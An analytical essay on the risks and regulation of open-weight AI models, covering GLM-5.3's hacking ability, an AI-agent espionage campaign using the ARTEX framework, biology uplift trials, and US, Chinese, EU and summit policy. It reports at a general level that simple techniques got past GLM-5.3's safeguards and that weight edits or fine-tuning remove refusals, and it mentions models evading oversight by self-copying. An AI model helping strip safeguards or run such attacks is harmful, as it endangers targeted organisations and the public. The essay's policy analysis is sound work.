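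Attacks were also cheap. The researchers gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack on Chrome. Building the attack took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The safeguards did little to prevent this kind of use. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

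CAISI, which has no models to sell, found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues cite this finding, which was published twelve days before their own. Joint British and American tests in July also suggest that GLM-5.3 added something new. The tests measured how often models reached the most serious stage of an ExploitBench attack, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3, then the strongest open model at hacking, never reached that stage in 41 tasks.

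But the best closed models in the July tests reached that stage in about 20 of the 41 tasks. If those results are comparable with Anthropic's, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best model of April but was still far behind the best models of July. So the warning that open models have become dangerous and the claim that they are well behind could both be true.

A dangerous ability doesn't necessarily lead to attacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a reply from Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. It is weaker evidence against quieter misuse, because victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and a model run on the attacker's own machine leaves no records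 with any company.

### The attacks in 14 countries

On 17 October, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike tracks as Vapor Panda began a campaign that left records. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), CrowdStrike found that within 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms, in at least 14 countries.

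The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. One agent assigned the work, and others planned and carried out the attack. If one route into a network failed, the agents tried another. A person gave instructions in Chinese at important points. The system ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, together with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

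CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in at nine organisations. It later told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports, but that number includes probable break-ins as well as confirmed ones. One of its executives, Adam Meyers, said that a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. (CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it too has an interest in how serious they seem.)

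These findings show that AI agents help attackers work faster and against more targets, but not how much open weights contributed. DeepSeek also sells access through an API, and the public accounts of the attacks do not establish whether the group used the API or a downloaded copy. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests the framework can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

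The price of the model probably made little difference to a group like this. Its planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens in a single break-in. AISI's tests, priced at the developers' own rates, cost an estimated $1.19 per 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17 or $1,190, and a state espionage group could easily afford either.

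Secrecy may matter more. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who use a hosted model risk revealing their methods and targets to the company that runs it, and that this risk had limited their use of AI agents until a capable open model arrived. If Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy, open weights helped it avoid that risk. If it used DeepSeek's API, the company could have stopped it but didn't, and the campaign would be an example of poor supervision rather than of the danger of publishing weights.

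Such attacks were becoming more common. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended, although some of the increase may reflect better detection. The developer of ARTEX withdrew its code in October because of the misuse, but copies continued to circulate.

### Biology: expert answers, but few successful novices

In biology, the evidence on what models know is much stronger than the evidence on what people can do with that knowledge.

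Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They fine-tuned it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. Even then, it performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities already available from open models.

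That was a better test than asking the model dangerous questions, because an attacker can also fine-tune it. The result was less reassuring for practical laboratory knowledge, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Zhang reports that the best models on that test, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. AISI's trends report says models now outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

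Someone who gets a good answer still has to carry out the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some had help from AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but by too little to rule out chance.

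The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists. But the difference in the main result is based on four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed quite a large effect. It also provides no evidence about newer models or trained scientists. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state programme with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction.

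The trial compared AI with the internet, not open models with closed ones. An open release would add to the danger mainly by helping someone whom a closed developer would have refused. It is uncertain how often that would matter, partly because information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that measures aimed at later steps may do more to prevent one.

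### How ten small risks become a large one

OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little danger because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models that did about as well on the laboratory test. The next developer can then cite gpt-oss to make the same argument about its own model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raised this moving-baseline objection as a general warning.

Suppose an attacker without any open model has a 5% chance of success. Suppose also that a rule lets a developer publish a model if it raises that chance by no more than one percentage point compared with the best open model then available, and that each developer publishes a model that raises it by the full point.

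| Release | Attacker's chance before it | Attacker's chance after it | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 6% | Yes |
| Second | 6% | 7% | Yes |
| Fifth | 9% | 10% | Yes |
| Tenth | 14% | 15% | Yes |

An attacker's chance of success has tripled even though every developer has obeyed the rule. If 100 attackers try each year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 15.

The problem is worse because a rise of one percentage point is very hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need roughly 8,000 attempts with each model to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 6%. A tester who made only a few hundred attempts would often find "no significant difference" ten times in a row.

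A model can also become more dangerous after release, because users can fine-tune away its protections. Tse and colleagues accept that a comparison on release day therefore doesn't settle how much harm may follow. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in January 2024, and allow a total increase of three points. In the example, regulators would then have to stop allowing open releases after the third. The first three developers would reach the limit and everyone else would have to keep their models closed, so the safety rule would help to concentrate control.

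Measuring from a fixed baseline can also attribute to open models changes they didn't cause. Suppose that better search engines and badly supervised closed models would have raised the attacker's chance to 11% without any open releases. Open models would then account for four of the ten points. A developer might also argue that a competitor was about to publish a similar model, so its release only brought the danger forward by a few weeks. That is sometimes true, but if every developer makes this argument, nobody takes responsibility for the total increase in danger.

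### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The invented example also assumes that defenders don't improve. If they used each new model to fix flaws, and this took 0.7 percentage points off the attacker's chance each time, ten releases would raise that chance from 5% to 8%, rather than to 15%. If defenders took off 1.2 points each time, it would fall to 3%. The argument over open release therefore depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

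Open models also help defenders. Anthropic said, even in its warning about GLM-5.3, that the model's abilities could help people secure their systems, and Hugging Face relied on an open model after the July break-in when closed ones refused to help. Defenders can also change their own software and see what happens inside their networks, while an attacker has to work from outside.

Zhang gives reasons to expect attackers to gain more than defenders. An attacker needs only one success, whereas a defender has to guard every way in. Attackers can also tolerate less reliable tools. An agent that fails nine times out of ten may still be good enough for an attacker, but a hospital can't let it repair its network. Zhang also cites an early survey of experts that suggests attackers will have an advantage, at least in the short term.

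The capability lag may partly offset this, because it gives defenders a head start. The organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview in April used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 became available to everyone about four months later, in August. By then, attackers could no longer exploit any of those flaws that developers had fixed and users had patched.

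Organisations without early access get a model of that ability only when it is released openly, on the same day as the attackers. Equal access therefore works best as a defence when people have already fixed the most serious flaws. This favours a delay before publication, but a delay helps only if organisations use it to fix flaws. Vapor Panda broke into a Greek government body using authentication keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never replaced those keys. Another four months would not have helped, because the organisation had already left them in place for four years.

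Developers can also try to publish models that help defenders more than attackers. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before release, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had better defensive abilities. It isn't clear how far developers can take this, because someone who wants to repair a flaw usually has to understand how an attacker would use it. Casper and colleagues list separating such closely related skills as an unsolved problem.

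Equal access to a model helps defenders less in biology than in software, and extra time helps them more. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw and send out the update within a day. A health ministry that gets a new model on the same day as a terrorist would still have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade millions of people to take it.

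## What do companies want, and what have governments decided?

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to delay publishing their models. In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports spread that some Trump administration officials wanted to stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and others responded publicly.

### The July letter

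Fortune (2026) reports that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The version Nvidia published had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August and credited Microsoft with shepherding the letter.

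OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX were not among the first 25 signatories, but all four are on the longer list Microsoft published on its website. Anthropic and the main Chinese developers are not on that list, although the Chinese computer maker Lenovo is. The letter's argument stayed the same as the list grew.

The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Hugging Face had just had that experience. The signatories asked policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrow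 laws and contracts to deal with unlawful copying.

The letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model, and it allows some restrictions, since it favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard works well for products a company can recall, but by the time someone demonstrates that a model with published weights has caused harm, copies may be on thousands of machines, and regulators can restrict only later models.

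### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote in a reply published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

His objection to a ban was practical. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business, so a rule for such businesses would not stop them. He asked for three other measures:

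- The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

The tests would look for cyber and biological risks, and for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thought even China's government might agree to some of it, because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

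The two sides were closer than the accusations suggested, since both opposed a blanket ban and wanted targeted rules on distillation. They mainly disagree about whether to require safety tests before a model is released or to wait for evidence of harm. Amodei wants tests before release, mainly because he fears that a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. If he is right, waiting for a demonstrated harm would be reckless, but if models add little to what attackers can already do, compulsory tests would slow useful releases for a small gain in safety. The laboratory evidence is still too limited to settle how much models add.

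Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that does badly in the tests. A closed developer could add filters, vet its customers and try again, but an open developer can't rely on such measures, so it might have to make the model less capable or keep the weights private. He mentions research that may make open models safer, but until it succeeds, a test that treats all models alike could end open release at the frontier. That might be the right outcome for a truly dangerous model, though it would feel a lot like a ban to the developer.

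### What each company stands to gain

| Company | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the July letter | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Meta | Signed at the start | Earns mostly from advertising, so it loses little when others run its models |
| OpenAI | Signed later | Sells access to closed models, and publishes a few open ones |
| Anthropic | Opposed a ban, asked for chip controls, action on distillation and compulsory tests | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones |
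| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3's weights | Wins users abroad, but gives up some API revenue |
| Alibaba | Publishes many Qwen models, but withheld its newest flagship | Sells cloud computing and API access |

OpenAI gave up very little by signing, because it can oppose a ban on other companies' weights while keeping its own best models closed. Meta, too, can defend open release in general and still decide model by model. Hedlin points to Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device, which is much easier to give away than a flagship.

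Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted a ban would shield American developers, including Anthropic, from competition. To that extent, he was arguing against his company's interest. But he does not mention that chip controls and action against distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

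The Chinese developers have their own reasons to play down distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted attempts by several of them, including Moonshot and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), to copy its models by distillation. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

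These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, because a company's motive for making a claim is separate from the evidence for it. The signatories say that broad access helps defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. Both sides have money at stake, so if that were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject both answers.

Knowing a company's interest still helps readers decide which claims to check elsewhere. They don't have to take Nvidia's word that open weights increase competition, because economists have found dozens of hosts selling the same models cheaply. They also don't have to rely on Anthropic for the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking, because CAISI tested the model too. But outsiders can't confirm Moonshot's account of how it trained K3.

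Interests also help explain what people omit. The July letter warns against leaving critical technology with a few providers of closed models, but does not mention that one company, Nvidia, dominates the market for AI chips.

### The United States: encouragement, threats and a limit on chips

The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly because it hoped American ones would become global standards. It has found Chinese open models much harder to deal with. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List in 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 the White House could sanction them.

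The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a file sends the company almost nothing. SiliconANGLE is therefore probably overstating the effect when it writes that a listing would in effect have banned American companies from using the models without a licence. Sanctions can restrict dealings in both directions, but the emergency-powers law behind most of them exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count.

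Officials have reportedly decided not to test Chinese open-weight models under the voluntary federal framework that Trump set up in June. CAISI can still test such a model after publication, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and it needs no permission to download the file. Those tests can warn people about a model, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it.

Congress has considered a milder approach. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to compare the adoption, cost, capabilities and performance of "foreign adversary" models with those of qualified American open models and publish its findings, according to the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the bill's sponsor. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it a double standard to promote American models while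 publicising the risks of foreign ones. That criticism is fair if the department examines only the foreign models for risks. Running the same tests on both would give buyers useful information.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee passed the bill in early September 2026, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature.

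A bill that informs buyers also avoids the legal trouble that a prohibition would cause. American export controls generally do not cover software that its owner has made public. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 stayed within that limit. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the rule controlled the weights of certain closed models. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026.

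Export controls can work on a closed model because the company that runs it can cut customers off. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models in this way because of a government decision. The export controls on Fable were removed in the week of 2 July, according to *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026).

Congress could extend export law to published weights, but the law would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a government licence to publish. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption code was protected speech and struck down the licensing rules for exporting it. The court later withdrew that ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley*, in 2000, a different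 appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can read a trillion numbers, so a judge might see a file of weights as closer to a machine than to a text. But researchers exchange weights to study them and check one another's results, which looks more like speech. A rule that delayed publication only after tests had shown a serious danger would probably have a better chance in court than a general rule against open weights.

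The Commerce Department released the strongest American measure on 16 November, a rule about chips in foreign data centres that does not mention weights. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, the computing power of more than about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s.

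That is enough to run 75 copies of Kimi K3 at ten H200s each, but it is very little for training. The largest Chinese training runs so far took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. A run of that size would take 750 H100s about two years at 40% of their rated speed.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and might slip into 2027 or later because of the restrictions. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. The effect would vary by company, because Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips, while Moonshot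 and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres.

This gives Amodei much of his first measure, but not the compulsory tests. It also means the American government, which says it supports open models, may reduce their supply more through its chip policy than it would have by banning their use.

### China: a draft on exports and a closed flagship

The Chinese Commerce Ministry's October draft would require export licences for 17 AI technologies and ban the export of six others, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). News reports often describe the draft simply as an export ban. The banned technologies include large models trained on "core data", a category of highly sensitive Chinese data, and technology that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.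 The most capable general models would need a licence, as would AI tools that find software flaws above a certain standard.

These remain proposals. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 20 November *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. But since 16 October, anyone who wants to export a listed technology, including by licensing a model's weights to a foreign company, has had to register with the ministry first. The duty also covers exports that had already begun.

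Registration hasn't stopped open releases. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry says open-source exports with an automatic licence could go ahead once the exporter has registered. This suggests the licences would be more a formality than a barrier, but the ministry has not published all the details.

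Even if registration were only paperwork, officials would now learn about a release in advance and could object before anyone downloaded the file. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form covers who will receive the technology and for what use, which a developer can hardly know for a public download. The form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

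Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their recent models and improved the defensive ones. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed export ban on hacking tools, but the developers may also be worried about misuse. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

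A skilled user can undo this kind of reduction by training the missing ability back in. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says that removing hacking material from the training data strikes a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Stan (2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, though Alibaba had withheld the weights of some of those too. The company promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

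The draft rules could explain Alibaba's decision to hold back the weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is over the proposed limit of 2 trillion, while foreigners could still use it through an API without an export licence. But ChinaTalk had pointed out that the draft also gave companies a reason to release weights early, since those already public when the rules take effect would be exempt.

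Commercial motives explain the choice at least as well. Alibaba claims that the model beats Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, and a company that can compete on quality has less need to give its product away. It also plans to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and paying API customers would help to use that capacity. Concern about misuse may have played a part too, since the company said it had strengthened the model's security. The public evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most. If Alibaba keeps withholding its flagship models after officials start granting automatic licences, the commercial explanation will look much stronger.

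### The European Union: an exemption that ends at the frontier

The EU's AI Act has four main requirements for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two.

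To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and must publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use. The Act doesn't require the training code or the detailed information about training data that the Open Source Initiative wants. But it is stricter about licences than many developers are. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence that restricts services with very large numbers of users, as Llama 2's did, does not qualify.

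The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether or not it publishes the weights, the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that much computing, but only a fifth of the amount that would by itself trigger China's proposed licence.

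An open developer can meet some of these duties only before release, because it can't monitor how people use their copies afterwards. The Act also would not normally place a developer's duties on someone who strips out a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally counts as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

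Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those American officials have under the voluntary framework, and they apply to foreign developers who offer models in Europe. It is less clear how well they would work against a company with no European offices or assets.

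### Can any of these rules reach a copy abroad?

Suppose that a company in Nairobi downloaded Kimi K3 in August 2026 and runs it on its own servers.

| Rule | Status | Effect on the Nairobi copy |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List or sanctions | Considered in 2025, threatened in July 2026 | None directly, but could deter American firms from hosting the model |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed by a House committee in September 2026 | None, though its reports might warn the company about a flaw |
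| US rule on chips in foreign data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | None, but could delay the model's successor |
| China's export controls | Draft, with registration in force since 16 October 2026 | None, because the draft exempts weights that are already public |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | None, unless the company offers a service in Europe |

If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall K3, Moonshot could delete the file from its own pages and ask Hugging Face to do the same. That would make the model harder to find for people who don't have it yet. The Nairobi company could ignore the order, and so could anyone it had given a copy to.

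Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. If an American model were as good as K3 and harder to misuse, the company might switch to it voluntarily, but a criminal who had chosen K3 for its weak safeguards would keep using it.

Only Kenya's government has direct authority over the machines in Nairobi. It could order the company to stop using the model or to delete it, if Kenyan law allowed this and someone had told the government about the copy.

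## What have the AI summits agreed about access and risk?

Nineteen countries have endorsed a text at each of the four big AI summits since 2023, counting New Zealand, which joined the first text almost a year late. One of them is Kenya, whose government is the only authority that could give orders about a copy of Kimi K3 in Nairobi. The United States and China are not among the 19, because China stayed out of the agreements in Seoul and the United States refused to sign in Paris.

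None of the four declarations is legally binding, and a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment. But they record what governments were willing to say together, which changed a lot in a little over two years.

| Summit | Who signed | Open models | Access for poorer countries | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing | Support for policies that build AI skills and capacity | Warning of catastrophic harm, and a call for developers to test powerful systems |
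| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | A government role in managing "publicly available" frontier models | Joint research and training | A plan to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | A focus on "open AI models", within national rules | A platform to fund public-interest AI | Praise for the earlier summits |
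| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "Open-source AI applications", "where appropriate" | A voluntary charter, which the signatories "take note of" | Nothing specific |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they gave the developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration does not mention open models, although Meta had released Llama 2 four months earlier. It defines frontier AI by what a model can do, so the definition covers both open and closed models.

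The Seoul summit produced two government texts. In one, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". A government can endorse that phrase without saying what it would do when the goals conflict.

The ministers who met the next day were more specific. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. As examples of severe risk, they said a model might give a non-state group meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

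The ministers also accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase that covers both models sold through a paid API and models that anyone can download. One of their suggested criteria was how well a model's safeguards withstand malicious manipulation, and open-weight models do badly on this measure.

No other summit came as close to a rule for open release. Agreed thresholds would let developers publish weaker models freely but require them to do more before publishing a dangerous one. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. China would not have been a party to them, since it attended the ministers' meeting without joining the agreements, according to MLex (2024). Chinese companies have since published many of the strongest open-weight models.

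The UK government announced that 16 developers, including Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each developer agreed to set its own risk thresholds after taking advice from governments, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Two years later Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, published GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking abilities. That doesn't prove that Zhipu broke its promise, because the company decides where its threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it.

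### Paris endorsed open models, and two governments refused to sign

In the Paris statement (reproduced in Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), governments endorsed open models for the first time at these summits. They said their solutions would focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", leaving each government free to set its own limits. They also made avoiding "market concentration" a priority and looked forward to the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue. On safety, they commended the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. The only specific danger they promised to keep working on was AI's effect on the reliability of information.

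Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, quote the British complaint that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. They infer the American position from Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, where he argued that governments should talk more about AI's opportunities and that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. A stronger section on risk might have won over Britain but would have made the text even harder for the United States to accept.

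The main practical product was a platform, launched with help from France, India and Germany, to fund public-interest AI, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). Its organisers, who called it Current AI, announced $400 million at the start and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. At their projected rate for 2026, the five American technology companies whose capital spending the UN panel added up would spend $2.5 billion in a little over a day.

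The fund can't match spending on that scale, but it can be useful without training a frontier model. The Paris signatories wanted it to support datasets, audits, training and technical help as well as models. Sunbird AI needed much the same support for its Ugandan language models.

A year later in New Delhi, Martin Tisné, who had led the summit's work on public-interest AI, argued for spending of this kind. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports that he warned against underused "white elephant" data centres and wanted more money for open-source projects and for ways to share data without exposing private information.

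The platform's founders are hard to hold to account for their progress because the Paris statement sets no sum, deadline or result for the platform to achieve. They could satisfy the statement by announcing that they had raised money, even if no clinic or school had yet used anything the money paid for.

### New Delhi put access first

The New Delhi summit, where Guterres complained about "a few billionaires", produced the text with the most signatures. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. (Early reports gave lower numbers, such as the 88 countries and organisations in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).)

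The signatories' statement on openness is weak. They agreed that "open-source AI applications", and other accessible approaches, "where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and adapt. This names applications but not models, so a free farming app could satisfy it while sending every question to a closed model. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, interprets "where appropriate" to mean that openness is good in the right context and not unconditionally. That is a fair interpretation, but the signatories did not say which contexts are right or who decides.

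India's own policy goes further than the text it negotiated. At the summit, the Indian start-up Sarvam AI released two language models, trained on government-subsidised computing power, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mittal also says that Indian officials restricted the versions of DeepSeek that ran on Chinese servers, because of where Indians' data would end up, but in closed meetings treated its published weights as a blueprint for building their own model.

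The main undertaking for poorer countries is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to the basic resources of AI and supporting local innovation. The 90 countries only took note of the charter, so the Carnegie Endowment overstates its status in describing it as adopted in the summit's final declaration. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

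India also proposed a platform called MAITRI, through which countries would share computing power, data and models. Another platform, the Global AI Impact Commons, is supposed to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.

Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds AI projects, told the panel on which Tisné spoke that "AI diffusion" sounded like trickle-down economics. His objection is a good one, because nothing in these undertakings requires chip owners to share their chips. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* makes much the same objection to open source as Widder and colleagues, noting that the largest companies invest in computing power and finished applications.

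Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam, promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems and to test their models better in neglected languages and cultures. A Kenyan health service could benefit from both. The companies' earlier promises in Seoul were all about dangerous capabilities, which neither of the new promises covers.

### Did the safety commitments survive?

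The summit declarations have mentioned safety less over time. Singh and colleagues counted 15 mentions in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. The New Delhi text also doesn't mention "risk" or "frontier". Its short section on "secure and trusted AI" supports voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

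Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year after rejecting the Paris statement, partly for being too weak on security. The New Delhi text doesn't seem to address that complaint. The United States probably signed because the text contains almost nothing that could slow developers down. The lack of demanding commitments probably also helps explain why the declaration attracted so many signatories.

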